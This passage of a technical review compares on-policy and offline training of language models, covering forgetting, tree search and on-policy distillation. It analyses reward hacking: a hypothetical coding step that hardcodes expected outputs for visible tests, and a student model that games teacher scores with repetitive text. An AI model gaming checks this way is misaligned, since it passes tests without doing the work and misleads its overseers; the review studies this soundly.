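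To find out which feature of GRPO limited forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues ran four methods on the chemistry questions. Two used fresh samples and two used stored answers, and in each pair only one method included failures. Both methods that used fresh samples caused little forgetting and both that used stored answers caused more, so learning from failures was not what protected the model. But the stored answers came from outside the model, so this test can't separate the effect of the data's age from that of their source.

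Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) filled that gap in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions, or solve Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle about reaching a target number. They compared GRPO with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on correct solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the other on the starting model's own correct solutions. They then measured the average drop, in percentage points, on tasks the model had not been trained on. The drops for the two smallest models were as follows.

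| Model and new task | Starting model's solutions | Larger model's solutions | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

Training on a model's own solutions does not prevent forgetting if they were all generated before training began. It reduced general knowledge slightly more than training on the larger model's solutions did. Chen and colleagues then repeated the supervised fine-tuning on two Qwen models but generated new solutions at the start of each pass through the problems, as STaR does. Accuracy on the new task matched or exceeded that of the earlier fine-tuning, with mild forgetting or none. This comparison is the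 clearest evidence that recency matters, because both procedures imitate the model's own correct solutions and drop its failures. Here too, occasionally generating new solutions gives most of the benefit of fully online training.

The damage from training on the starting model's solutions is surprising because Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only a model's passing solutions gives the perfect policy closest to it in KL divergence. Imitating those solutions should therefore move the model as little as possible. But the proof applies to the full distribution of passing solutions, and Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on at most five solutions to each problem, twice over. A model that starts to memorize those particular texts moves further than it would by matching the full distribution. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned the new task less well, even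 with more passes over the data.

Chen and colleagues also tested other explanations for GRPO's advantage. Removing its KL penalty made little difference in most cases, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. They also replaced GRPO with plain REINFORCE, which ignores failed solutions. On Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B gained 7.5 points with REINFORCE and 60.4 with GRPO, and neither run caused any forgetting. On instruction following, it gained 17.8 points with REINFORCE and 18.4 with GRPO. Forgetting was 7.7 points with REINFORCE and 3.4 with GRPO, compared with 27.8 for fine-tuning on the larger model's solutions. Training on failures therefore helps mostly with learning the new task, which fits the theory that dropping them from fresh data only makes the gradient noisier.

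The two groups disagree about KL divergence. Across all their runs, Chen and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.52 between the divergence and the amount of forgetting. When Qwen 1.5B learned general knowledge from its own stored solutions, the divergence was only 3.0, but its scores on other tasks fell by 14 points. When it learned Countdown with GRPO, the divergence was 34.9, and its scores on other tasks fell by less than one point. Divergences on different tasks may not be comparable, since a puzzle can demand a large change in behaviour that affects little else. But even on a single task, the method with the higher divergence sometimes caused less forgetting. A large divergence is a reasonable warning sign during training, but a model can still lose abilities when the divergence is small.

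Training on fresh data can still make a model forget earlier skills. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, fully online training on chat prompts lowered the model's Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and math prompts together prevented this drop, and the model scored 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval. The chat runs used a reward model that favoured longer answers, and optimizing against it may have moved the model far from its original behaviour. This explanation is consistent with a simulation by Chen and colleagues, in which on-policy training began to cause forgetting once the new task was far enough from anything the model already did.

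### Small models and short tasks

Most of these experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the one that used a 32-billion-parameter model had no online run for comparison. A larger model might need fewer updates to learn the same task and so drift less, or it might train for far longer and drift more. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know whether their link between KL divergence and forgetting holds at the largest scales.

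The tests of delay also cover a narrow range of tasks. Nearly all of them used mathematics problems, where the model writes one answer and a program checks it immediately. Agents that browse, run code and call other software produce much longer trajectories of very uneven length. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this unevenness as a reason to generate and train at the same time, which makes the data for these tasks stale. Some of the systems that *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) surveys replace the weights while a trajectory is in progress, so different versions of the model write different parts of it.

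Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that occasional refreshes would suit such agents because training could continue while long trajectories finish, but they did not test this. In a task with hundreds of steps, a small change in the model can lead it to open a different file or run a different command early on, and everything after that point differs from the stored trajectory. A delay of 100 updates did no harm on Math500 but could be too long for such a task.

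## Experiments on tree search before training and during training

The stored solutions in most of these experiments came from independent attempts. A tree search can find better solutions, and it also lets developers estimate how good each step was by comparing the outcomes of solutions that share their first few steps and then diverge. Developers can run the search before training and store the results, or rerun it with the current model throughout training.

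### Turning a tree into training data

In offline training, developers run a search on every problem with the model held fixed, extract examples from the search trees, and fine-tune the model on them. Most systems then repeat the cycle with the improved model, which makes them a form of expert iteration.

The examples can be whole paths through the tree that end in the right answer, or pairs of steps that follow the same partial solution. In the divisor problem, two branches might share the factorization 2³ × 3² × 5, after which one allows each prime to be absent from a divisor and the other multiplies 3 × 2 × 1. DPO on that pair raises the probability of the first continuation relative to the second and treats the factorization as part of the question. This avoids a problem Oh and colleagues found with whole failed solutions, where penalizing the failure also penalized the correct steps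 in it.

Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, trained models on whole solutions found by tree search. They guided the search with a process reward model, kept the solutions whose answers matched an answer key, and used the finished trees to produce new labels for the reward model. They ran two rounds on each of three models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score on three benchmarks rose from 24.8% to 29.0%, compared with 26.8% when it was trained on independent samples with the right answer. Tree search also gave the best average for the other two models. However, the training problems were mainly mathematics, and those two models finished with lower scores on the MATH benchmark than they started with. One of them gained in the first round, then fell from 31.1% to 24.4% in the second. Their higher averages came from the other two benchmarks, so the averages are weak evidence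 that search made these models better at mathematics.

In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale, with 747,000 problems and four rounds. The model wrote each step as a comment followed by Python code, and the search discarded any step whose code failed to run. For each problem, they kept the two correct solutions whose steps had the highest average scores in the tree. These scores were too noisy to use as exact values but could separate good steps from bad, so they also trained a process reward model on pairs of good and bad steps.

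Their best-known result is raising a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH from 58.8% to 90.0%. The 90.0% figure includes a search at test time, in which the reward model is used to select among 64 solutions. Answering once without search, the trained model scored 78.4%. More than half of the gain from 58.8% to 78.4% came in the first round, when the model was trained to imitate solutions from a search with a 236-billion-parameter model. The three later rounds, on data from the 7-billion-parameter model's own searches, raised the score from 69.6% to 78.4%.

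Guan and colleagues also compared sources of training data directly by fine-tuning the original model on two correct solutions per problem. These solutions came from random samples, the top-ranked of 32 samples, or tree search. The table gives percent accuracy without search at test time.

| Source of the solutions | MATH | AIME 2024 | College Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random correct samples | 72.4 | 10.0 | 48.0 |
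| Rejection sampling with a reward model | 73.4 | 13.3 | 50.8 |
| Tree search | 78.4 | 26.7 | 52.5 |

A five-point gain on MATH from better data alone is substantial, but some of it probably comes from covering more problems. The search made 16 attempts at each problem, then 64 more at those it had not solved, and up to 128 if necessary. These extra attempts, which the samplers did not get, raised the share of olympiad-level problems with a usable solution from 62% to 81%.

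The extra search went to the problems where wrong reference answers do the most harm. Guan and colleagues checked 20 of the problems that stayed unsolved and found that 19 had wrong reference answers. If any of the problems that the extra search did solve also had wrong reference answers, every solution it kept for them reached a wrong answer. Guan and colleagues don't report how many such problems there were. Requiring the code to run removes some bad steps, but code can run and still compute the wrong thing.

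### The same search with old and new models

None of these results shows whether the trees need to come from a recent version of the model. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing an offline run, in which the starting model built every tree, with an online run, in which the latest model built the trees for each new batch of problems. Both runs paired the best and worst continuations at each depth of the tree and trained on the pairs with DPO. A third run used the latest model but compared whole solutions, without a tree.

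The starting model was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that the researchers had already fine-tuned on mathematics and programming. GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, ARC-C consists of hard science exam questions, and CSQA tests common sense.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-C | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75.9 | 28.9 | 60.6 | 54.1 |
| Trees from the starting model | 79.9 | 31.9 | 70.8 | 68.5 |
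| Trees from the latest model | 80.7 | 32.2 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| Whole solutions from the latest model | 79.7 | 32.9 | 75.3 | 63.1 |

Fresh trees added less than a point in mathematics and about six points on the other two benchmarks. Xie and colleagues explain that stored data can be good enough when the starting model is already good at the subject. This fits the results, since the earlier fine-tuning had covered mathematics but not science or common sense.

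The six-point gap may partly reflect unequal amounts of training. On the science and common-sense questions, the offline run used 19% of the training problems and the online run used 48%. The researchers stopped training when accuracy levelled off. If the offline run stopped early for that reason, the difference is a result of stale data and the comparison is fair. If it stopped for another reason, more training might have closed part of the gap. Online accuracy also rose and fell in cycles, so the scores depend somewhat on when each run ended.

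Xie and colleagues also prove that training on pairs from a fixed source can fail. DPO lowers the probability of a bad answer only if that answer appears in a pair. If a new mistake, such as the answer 23 to the divisor problem, is missing from the stored pairs, training can bring the loss on every pair to zero without making that mistake less likely. A model that keeps generating its own pairs will eventually produce the mistake and learn to avoid it. The proof assumes that each round reduces the loss completely, which real training doesn't do. Xie and colleagues suggest that this incomplete training may be why accuracy moved in cycles.

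In mathematics, better labels helped more than newer search trees. The search judged steps partly by asking the model whether they looked right. When the search could also use reference solutions, the accuracy of its labels rose from 81.2% to 97.9%, and the model's score on MATH rose from 32.2% to 34.7%. Some of the gain on MATH may come from the reference solutions themselves, which the model had not written.

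### TreeRL

The method of Xie and colleagues needed about two minutes of search per problem, so a single pass through 24,000 problems would take roughly 30 days on one processor. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the main reason such searches are rare in online training. A conventional tree search proceeds one step at a time, while text-generation software is efficient only when it writes many long passages at once.

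Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRL*, designed a search that needs only two rounds of generation. The current model first writes six complete solutions to a problem. In each one, the program finds the two tokens where the model was most uncertain, skipping those near the end. From each of these points, the model then writes two new continuations that run to an answer. Each of the six trees then has five solutions, for a total of 30. Common branching points include "Since", "But" and "wait", where an argument is likely to change direction. The paper calls its measure of uncertainty entropy, but the formula it gives is the negative log probability of the token that the model wrote, which is high when the model assigned that token a low probability.

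The extra solutions take fewer tokens than independent ones because they reuse the text before the branching point. The chosen points are spread roughly evenly along the solutions, so a new branch requires generating about half a solution on average. A tree with one full solution and four branches uses about as many tokens as three full solutions, and six trees use about as many as 18. Hou and colleagues compared six such trees with 16 independent solutions on 500 olympiad-level problems. The trees used 12% more tokens and contained at least one correct answer for 56.9% of the problems, compared with 52.4% for independent sampling and 54.8% for trees that branched at random points.

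They call the search on-policy, which is nearly true. The program chooses where to branch, which makes some partial solutions more common than they would be in independent samples. But no score influences that choice, so the search departs from the policy's distribution much less than a search that keeps only promising branches.

The tree then gives each step its own credit. The value $V(s)$ of a step is the share of correct answers among the solutions that pass through it. With $n(s)$ for the number of those solutions,

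$$R(s)=\frac{\big[V(s)-V(\text{root})\big]+\big[V(s)-V(\text{parent})\big]}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

where the root's value is the share of correct answers among all solutions to the problem. Suppose this is 0.40. A parent step leads to eight solutions, four of them correct, so its value is 0.50. One of its continuations leads to four solutions, three of them correct, for a value of 0.75. That step gains 0.35 over the root and 0.25 over its parent, which adds up to 0.60. Dividing by the square root of four gives a credit of 0.30. The other continuation has one correct solution in four, and its credit is −0.20.

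The credit is divided because a shared step appears in several training sequences. The step with a credit of 0.30 appears in four, so its total credit is 1.2. Without the division, it would be 2.4.

The gain over the root contributes less than it seems to, because ordinary scoring of the same solutions already includes it. If training scored each whole solution as right or wrong and subtracted the average of 0.40, the four copies of the step would receive 0.6 three times and −0.4 once. These scores sum to 1.4, which is four times the gain over the root. Only the gain over the parent adds new information, by indicating where a solution started to go right or wrong.

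These values are also noisy. If a step's true success rate is 50%, three or more of its four solutions will be correct 31% of the time. In the trees that Hou and colleagues trained on, values come from at most five solutions, and many come from only one.

The experiments used three models, trained with both kinds of sampling and tested on five mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

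| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Independent sampling | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 24.7 | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 36.0 | 41.6 | 44.5 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.6 | 64.5 | 65.8 |

Tree search had a higher average than independent sampling for all three models. For Qwen-2.5-14B, the two methods performed about equally for the first 100 updates, and then tree search pulled ahead. The gain was largest on the 2024 AIME, where accuracy was 28.0% with tree search and 22.2% with independent sampling, and close to zero on MATH500. On three general benchmarks for knowledge, chat and following instructions, the averages were 64.9 with tree search and 64.2 with independent sampling.

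With 16 problems per update, the two methods generated roughly the same number of tokens, but tree search gave 480 solutions to train on and independent sampling gave 256. When Hou and colleagues trained on only 16 of the 30 tree solutions per problem, the average for Qwen-2.5-14B fell by 3.2 points to about 41.3%, slightly below the 41.6% from independent sampling. The benefit therefore seems to depend on getting nearly twice as many training solutions from a similar number of tokens, which still helps where generation is the bottleneck. However, the search took about twice as long as independent sampling because existing software isn't built for it.

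How the credit is calculated also matters. Leaving out the gain over the parent lowered performance by 1.3 points, and leaving out the division by the square root lowered it by 1.9. Hou and colleagues did not report a run that scored the tree solutions only by their final answers, so the total contribution of step credit is unknown.

They also don't report a run that trained offline on the same trees. Both methods they compare generate new solutions with the current model at every update. The result supports using trees within online training, but it doesn't show that trees work better online than offline. Xie and colleagues came closer to testing that, and they found almost no difference in mathematics.

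### Reward hacking with on-policy trees

Hou and colleagues argue that credit from on-policy trees is "inherently resistant to reward hacking", and they cite DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempt at tree search as evidence of the problems with offline tree search. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) repeats the criticism and attributes the problem to process reward models that stay fixed while the policy changes. That problem comes more from the fixed scorer than from the use of stored solutions. *ReST-MCTS* and *rStar-Math* both retrained their scorers between rounds, and both used an answer key to make the final decision on which solutions to keep.

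TreeRL has no learned step scorer, so a model can't get credit for steps that merely score well with one. It calculates its values from the current model's solutions at every update, so they can't become outdated as a fixed scorer can.

Every value in the tree still depends on the final check. In the programming version of the divisor problem, 12% of attempts pass. Suppose one step in the tree is to return the expected outputs for the two visible inputs, and all four solutions that follow from it pass. If the root and the parent both have a value of 0.12, this step gets a credit of 0.88. A legitimate step that leads to a working function half the time gets 0.38. The hack gets more credit because it passes more reliably, and that credit goes to the step where the hack begins.

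Scoring whole solutions would also reward the hack, but less precisely, so step credit could help a model learn a hack faster for the same reason that it helps the model learn a good method faster. This is a prediction from the formula, and Hou and colleagues did not measure reward hacking. Their main results are accuracy scores, mostly on mathematics problems with a single correct answer, where the check is hard to exploit except by a lucky guess.

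### Later searches inside reinforcement learning

TreeRL avoids conventional Monte Carlo tree search because it takes a lot of computation. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) used it, but only on hard problems, which the model solved in fewer than a quarter of its attempts. Training started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was barely improving after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. If a search found no correct solution, training used the wrong solution that the model had been most confident in, which worked better than using a random wrong one.

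Unlike TreeRL's, this experiment matched total computing time. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks started at 61.70%. After about 330 processor-hours, it was 62.95% with search and 61.78% with continued ordinary training. The gain from search is small, but ordinary training did not match it even after nearly 1,900 processor-hours, when it reached 62.02%.

However, the first version, which added only search, scored 60.27%, below the starting model. A new rule for updating the values of steps raised this to 61.38%, with every step in a solution still receiving the solution's final score. Giving each step its own credit raised it to 61.85%. TreeRL lacks this comparison, though the difference is only about half a point. The rest of the improvement came from changing how credit was scaled and how branches were chosen. These comparisons used the same six benchmarks as the final result,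 so the last version may look slightly better than it would on new problems.

*DeepSearch* also mixes fresh and stored data. When a search solves a problem that the model still finds hard after training, the program saves the solution. When the problem comes up again, the model trains on the saved solution together with new attempts. Searching again would be slow, since one tree for an extremely hard problem took about 18 minutes. Wu and colleagues say that reusing solutions saves time and prevents forgetting, but their step-by-step comparison of versions doesn't isolate the effect of reusing them.

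The choice of solutions from a tree can matter as much as the search itself. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) replaces visit counts with learned estimates of how far the search has explored each step, and also uses these estimates to choose solutions for training. Restoring visit counts in the search lowered average accuracy by 2.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.3 for Qwen3-4B. Keeping the learned estimates but removing two parts of the training procedure, including the rule for choosing solutions, lowered it by 1.5 and 5.1 points. Other work tries to make the trees smaller. *Long Live The Balance* (2026) describes the large number of branches as the main obstacle to online use and cites TreePO, which limits the width of the tree.

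Step credit can also come from stored trees. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained models not to give in when a user wrongly disputes a correct answer or states something false. They ran the search first and rewarded each step by how much it reduced the model's uncertainty about the correct answer. Then they trained on the stored solutions with PPO's clipped rule. For the same KL divergence from the starting model, training on solutions from the search increased reward more than training on solutions from prompting or best-of-n sampling. The comparison included only stored solutions, so it doesn't show whether building new trees during training would have done better.

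*SEEA-R1* (2025) compares three ways of training on tree search in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The peak success rate on unfamiliar tasks was 32.5% with a tree-based version of GRPO, 25.4% with DPO and 16.8% with supervised fine-tuning. The paper attributes this order to GRPO being on-policy and describes DPO as fundamentally off-policy, but DPO can also train on fresh pairs, as it did in Lanchantin and colleagues' online runs. Supervised fine-tuning also ignores failed attempts, and all three methods use different losses, so GRPO's seven-point lead over DPO could come from the loss, the age of the data or both.

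## Experiments on learning from a stronger model's solutions

The results so far mostly favour training a model on its own solutions, but the best-known comparison in the field favoured imitating a stronger model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. The first went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. The second imitated solutions from R1, DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model, and had no reinforcement learning. The table gives percent accuracy with one attempt per problem. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

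| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Imitating R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

### The teacher's ability and its cost

The models that wrote the two copies' solutions also differed in size and ability. R1 has 671 billion parameters and scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning had worked much better on DeepSeek's large base model than on the 32-billion-parameter one. In a run called R1-Zero, which used no worked examples, it raised the large model's score from 15.6% to 71.0%. The large model evidently found ways of solving problems that the small one did not find in 10,000 steps, and the copy trained on R1's solutions learned them by imitation.

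About 600,000 of DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples were reasoning problems. For these, DeepSeek sampled several solutions from a model that had just finished reinforcement learning, kept the correct ones, and dropped any that mixed languages or were hard to read. The imitated data therefore also came from on-policy training. In effect, the experiment compares training a small model on-policy with training a large model on-policy and then having a small model copy its filtered solutions.

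Training the large teacher model took roughly 147,000 processor-hours. A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports about 198 hours on 512 processors for R1-Zero, about 80 more hours for R1, and another 5,000 processor-hours to produce the fine-tuning data. DeepSeek could spread this compute over six students, and other developers can download the teacher without training it themselves. For them, imitation takes very little compute. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter student on only 920 solutions with 16 processors. According to the paper, reinforcement learning at that size usually needs more than 10,000 training samples, 64 processors and two days.

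Guo and colleagues conclude that small models trained with reinforcement learning alone may never match distilled ones, even with enormous computation. They add that surpassing the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, since distillation needs an already trained teacher. Reinforcement learning on the distilled students gave significant further gains, which the published scores don't include.

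The strongest teacher is not always the best one for a given student. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes pretraining experiments in which better teachers helped a student of fixed size up to a point, then made it worse. The best teacher also changed when the training budget grew. These students learned from ordinary web text, so the exact relationship may not hold for reasoning. Still, the results fit the theory that imitation suffers when the student can't represent its teacher.

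### On-policy distillation

Imitation gives the student a strong model's help, but only on partial solutions that the strong model wrote. On-policy distillation applies that help to the student's own attempts. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a simple version:

1. The student writes a solution, and the program records the probability it gave to each token.
2. The teacher reads the solution in a single pass, without writing anything, and gives its own probability for each of those tokens.
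3. The program subtracts one log probability from the other to get a reward for each token.
4. Training makes tokens with a positive reward more probable and tokens with a negative reward less probable.
5. The updated student writes new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

With $\pi_T$ for the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ for the student, the reward for token $y_t$ is

$$A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

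The average of this quantity over the student's own text is the negative reverse KL divergence, so raising it brings the student closer to the teacher.

Suppose the student has factorised 360 correctly and then starts to multiply 3 × 2 × 1. The student gives the first "3" a probability of 0.6, but the teacher puts most of its probability on a 4 and gives the "3" only 0.03. The reward for that token is log(0.03/0.6), or about −3.0, so the penalty falls where the mistake begins. When the student then writes "= 6", both models give it a probability close to 1 and the reward is close to zero. GRPO would have given every token in this solution the same advantage of −0.48, including those in the correct factorisation.

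The method needs no answer key, and the student can learn from unfinished solutions. But the teacher's probability for one token doesn't show what the student should have written instead. As Song and Zheng explain, a penalty on one token raises the scores of the others in proportion to the probability the student already gives them. If the student gave 0.39 to "2" and 0.01 to the correct "4", the score of the wrong "2" rises 39 times as much. Later samples can correct this, as long as the student sometimes writes "4". Thinking Machines Lab therefore starts from a student that has already imitated a large set of solutions, so that it has some chance of writing the right tokens.

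### Accuracy and cost

Thinking Machines Lab first trained Qwen3-8B-Base to imitate solutions to 400,000 problems, which brought it to 60% on the 2024 AIME. The lab then compared three ways to raise that score to about 70%.

| Further training | AIME 2024 | Student's computation (operations) | Teacher's computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, up to 2 million problems | about 70% (extrapolated) | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 3.4 × 10²¹ |
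| Reinforcement learning, by the Qwen team | 68% | similar to imitation | none |
| On-policy distillation | 70% | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ |

On-policy distillation took about 150 updates. It used about 9 times less compute than imitation if the teacher's solutions already existed, and about 30 times less if the teacher had to generate them. Much of the second saving comes from having the small model generate the text, while the large one only scores it.

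The table makes the comparison look more direct than it is. The lab extrapolated the imitation trend to 2 million problems from runs on fewer problems, which assumes that progress would not stall. The reinforcement learning result came from the Qwen team at Alibaba, which started from a similar but not identical model.

The Qwen team's own figures make a better comparison because both methods started from models trained with the same kind of imitation. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 processor-hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800. On GPQA Diamond, reinforcement learning scored 61.3% and distillation scored 63.3%. The processor-hours exclude the teacher's training, so the tenfold reduction applies only to developers who already have a suitable teacher.

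*SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared imitation and on-policy distillation using the same teacher and the same 5,000 programming tasks. The student, Qwen3.5-9B, had already completed its developer's full training. It acted as an agent, editing a code repository and running commands to fix each reported fault. The table gives the percentage of faults fixed on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software projects.

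| Training | Verified | Pro | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | 35.9 | 43.0 |
| Imitating the teacher's attempts | 54.8 | 34.5 | 40.5 |
| On-policy distillation | 61.7 | 37.9 | 45.2 |

Imitation made the student worse on all three benchmarks. But He et al. did not filter the teacher's attempts, so the student also imitated the failed ones. They expect that keeping only successful attempts would recover part of the lost performance.

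The result is consistent with DeepSeek's. R1's students were mostly base models with little reasoning ability to lose, and they learned from a very large, filtered dataset. Qwen3.5-9B already had good habits, and training on 5,000 unfiltered attempts by another model was enough to disrupt them. Imitation seems most useful for teaching a model abilities it hardly has, and on-policy distillation for improving abilities it already has. This is an interpretation of several results, since no single experiment here varies the student's starting ability while keeping everything else fixed.

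### Gains with one teacher

If on-policy distillation can only adjust what the student already writes, it should make good solutions more common without adding new ones. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* with a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained to imitate R1. The teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was the same model after other researchers had trained it further with reinforcement learning.

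The student's accuracy on 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026 rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. Its success rate rose on 90.6% of the problems it could already solve, and the average gain on those problems was 22.6 points. But the trained student's advantage over the original shrank as both got more attempts per problem, and it disappeared at 256 attempts. A second teacher, also made by applying reinforcement learning to the original student, produced smaller gains and the same pattern.

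After 256 attempts at each problem, there were five that only the student trained by JustRL had solved. Cui and colleagues gave the original student 768 more attempts at these and checked the solutions by hand. The original student solved two of the five in the extra attempts. It had already solved two more, but the checker had missed those solutions. On the last problem, the trained student had reached the right answer by an invalid argument, so training had not made any of the five newly solvable.

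The audit could only raise the original student's count, because it gave that student extra attempts on problems it had missed and gave the trained student none. Cui and colleagues therefore say that the final counts, 73 solvable problems for the original student and 65 for the trained one, don't show that training lost eight problems. The audit does show that the apparent new abilities weren't new, since the original student could also solve those problems when given more attempts.

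This matters less in practice than it may seem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts is not reliable enough for most purposes, so making the solution common is a large improvement. The teachers were also versions of the student, so they may have had few new methods to pass on. A much stronger teacher could give a different result, though it could still teach only through tokens that the student sometimes writes. Imitation doesn't have this restriction, which may partly explain why it did so well in DeepSeek's comparison.

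### Collapse with another teacher

Cui and colleagues then reproduced a failure that other researchers had reported. They used Qwen3-4B to teach Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with no training in reasoning, and limited its solutions to 8,192 tokens. The table gives the results on the same AIME problems.

| Model | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Hit the length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
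| Teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The teacher's solutions almost never reached the length limit, but training on its scores made the student's do so nearly every time. The loss settled as smoothly as in the successful run, so the training curves did not show the problem, and accuracy even rose a little.

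To find the cause, Cui and colleagues took responses that each student had written before training, ranked them by average reward per token, and divided them into ten groups. With JustRL as the teacher, the groups with higher rewards had more correct answers and shorter solutions. With Qwen3-4B, the highest-reward group had almost no correct answers and far more long and repetitive text. One response in that group consisted almost entirely of "T 10" repeated 2,043 times.

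This fits the definition of reward hacking. The proxy reward is the teacher's score for each token, and the true reward is a solved problem. The student learned to get high scores without solving the problems. It also fit the teacher's scores more strongly than the successful student did, so training had not simply broken down. Cui and colleagues used the student's log probabilities to measure how far training separated the tenth of responses with the highest rewards from the tenth with the lowest. The gap grew to 0.07 in the successful run and to about 26 in the collapsed one.

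Repetition probably scores well because it is predictable. After a hundred copies of "T 10", almost any language model will assign a high probability to another. Suppose a response begins with ten strange tokens that receive −5 each and then repeats itself for 8,000 tokens with rewards near zero. Its average reward is about −0.006 per token, while a sensible attempt that differs slightly from the teacher's style at every step might average −0.3. The training loss also averaged over the tokens in each response, so the few tokens that started the loop carried very little weight.

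Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable", in the sense that a low divergence always means behaviour that is likely under the teacher. Cui and colleagues' result shows a weakness in that claim. A student that matched the teacher after every possible partial solution would write like the teacher and wouldn't start the loop, but a student that is still far from the teacher can improve its score by writing text where the two are easy to match. The teacher's next-token probabilities predict how a text continues, and the continuation of a bad text can be very easy to predict.

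Cui and colleagues saw a similar failure with two larger teachers, Qwen3-8B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They then tried two remedies without changing the teacher.

The first was to mask responses that hit the length limit, so that the student learned nothing from them. The masked run began to degenerate like the original but then recovered, although only about 10% of its responses still contributed to training. Average accuracy on AIME and AMC problems was 13.2%, compared with 10.2% without masking. The gain was 2.6 points with the 30-billion-parameter teacher and only 0.5 with Qwen3-8B. Masking by length also misses repetitive responses that stop before the limit, such as another high-reward response that repeated ".slfwith" more than 2,000 times.

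The second remedy was an SFT warm-up, in which Cui and colleagues replaced the base model with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on worked solutions. Even before further training, this student rarely wrote repetitive text, so the teacher's scores had little of it to amplify. It reached 16.4% accuracy without collapsing. Part of that lead comes from starting with a better model rather than from avoiding the hack.

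He and colleagues saw similar symptoms that probably had a different cause. One of their students, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air, began repeating itself severely while its loss kept falling. That run scored the student's most likely tokens at each position instead of only the token it wrote. The formula they used can push probability away from all the scored tokens, even where student and teacher agree, and towards tokens the teacher never scores. The version that scored only the written token remained stable. The fault seems to lie more in the loss than in the teacher's preferences, though He and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation.

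### Lightning OPD

On-policy distillation normally keeps the teacher running throughout training. In *Lightning OPD*, Wu, Han and Cai (2026) remove this requirement. They first train the student to imitate the teacher, then have it write one solution to each problem. They run the teacher once to score every token of these solutions, and store the scores. Only the student's probabilities change during the training that follows.

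With Qwen3-8B-Base as the student and Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the offline version of on-policy distillation raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 63.7% after imitation to 69.9%, compared with 68.5% for the ordinary version. It took 30 processor-hours instead of 120, not counting the imitation stage. It also allowed a larger experiment on a single eight-processor machine, which could not hold a 30-billion-parameter student and teacher at the same time.

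Stale data did no harm in this comparison, whereas offline DPO achieved only a little over half of online DPO's gain on Math500. The short training run probably explains some of the difference. Training used 150 updates of 256 solutions each on about 17,000 problems, so the student saw each stored solution only two or three times. In the run with a 4-billion-parameter student, most of the gain came in the first 50 updates, before the first pass through the data was over. Wu and colleagues prove that the offline and online updates are identical at the start and that the possible difference between them grows as the student changes, but the student had little time to change in these runs.

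Training also covered only the first 4,096 tokens of a solution, though the models could write up to 32,768 when tested on mathematics. Neither version was therefore trained to recover from mistakes late in a long solution, where fresh data should in theory help most.

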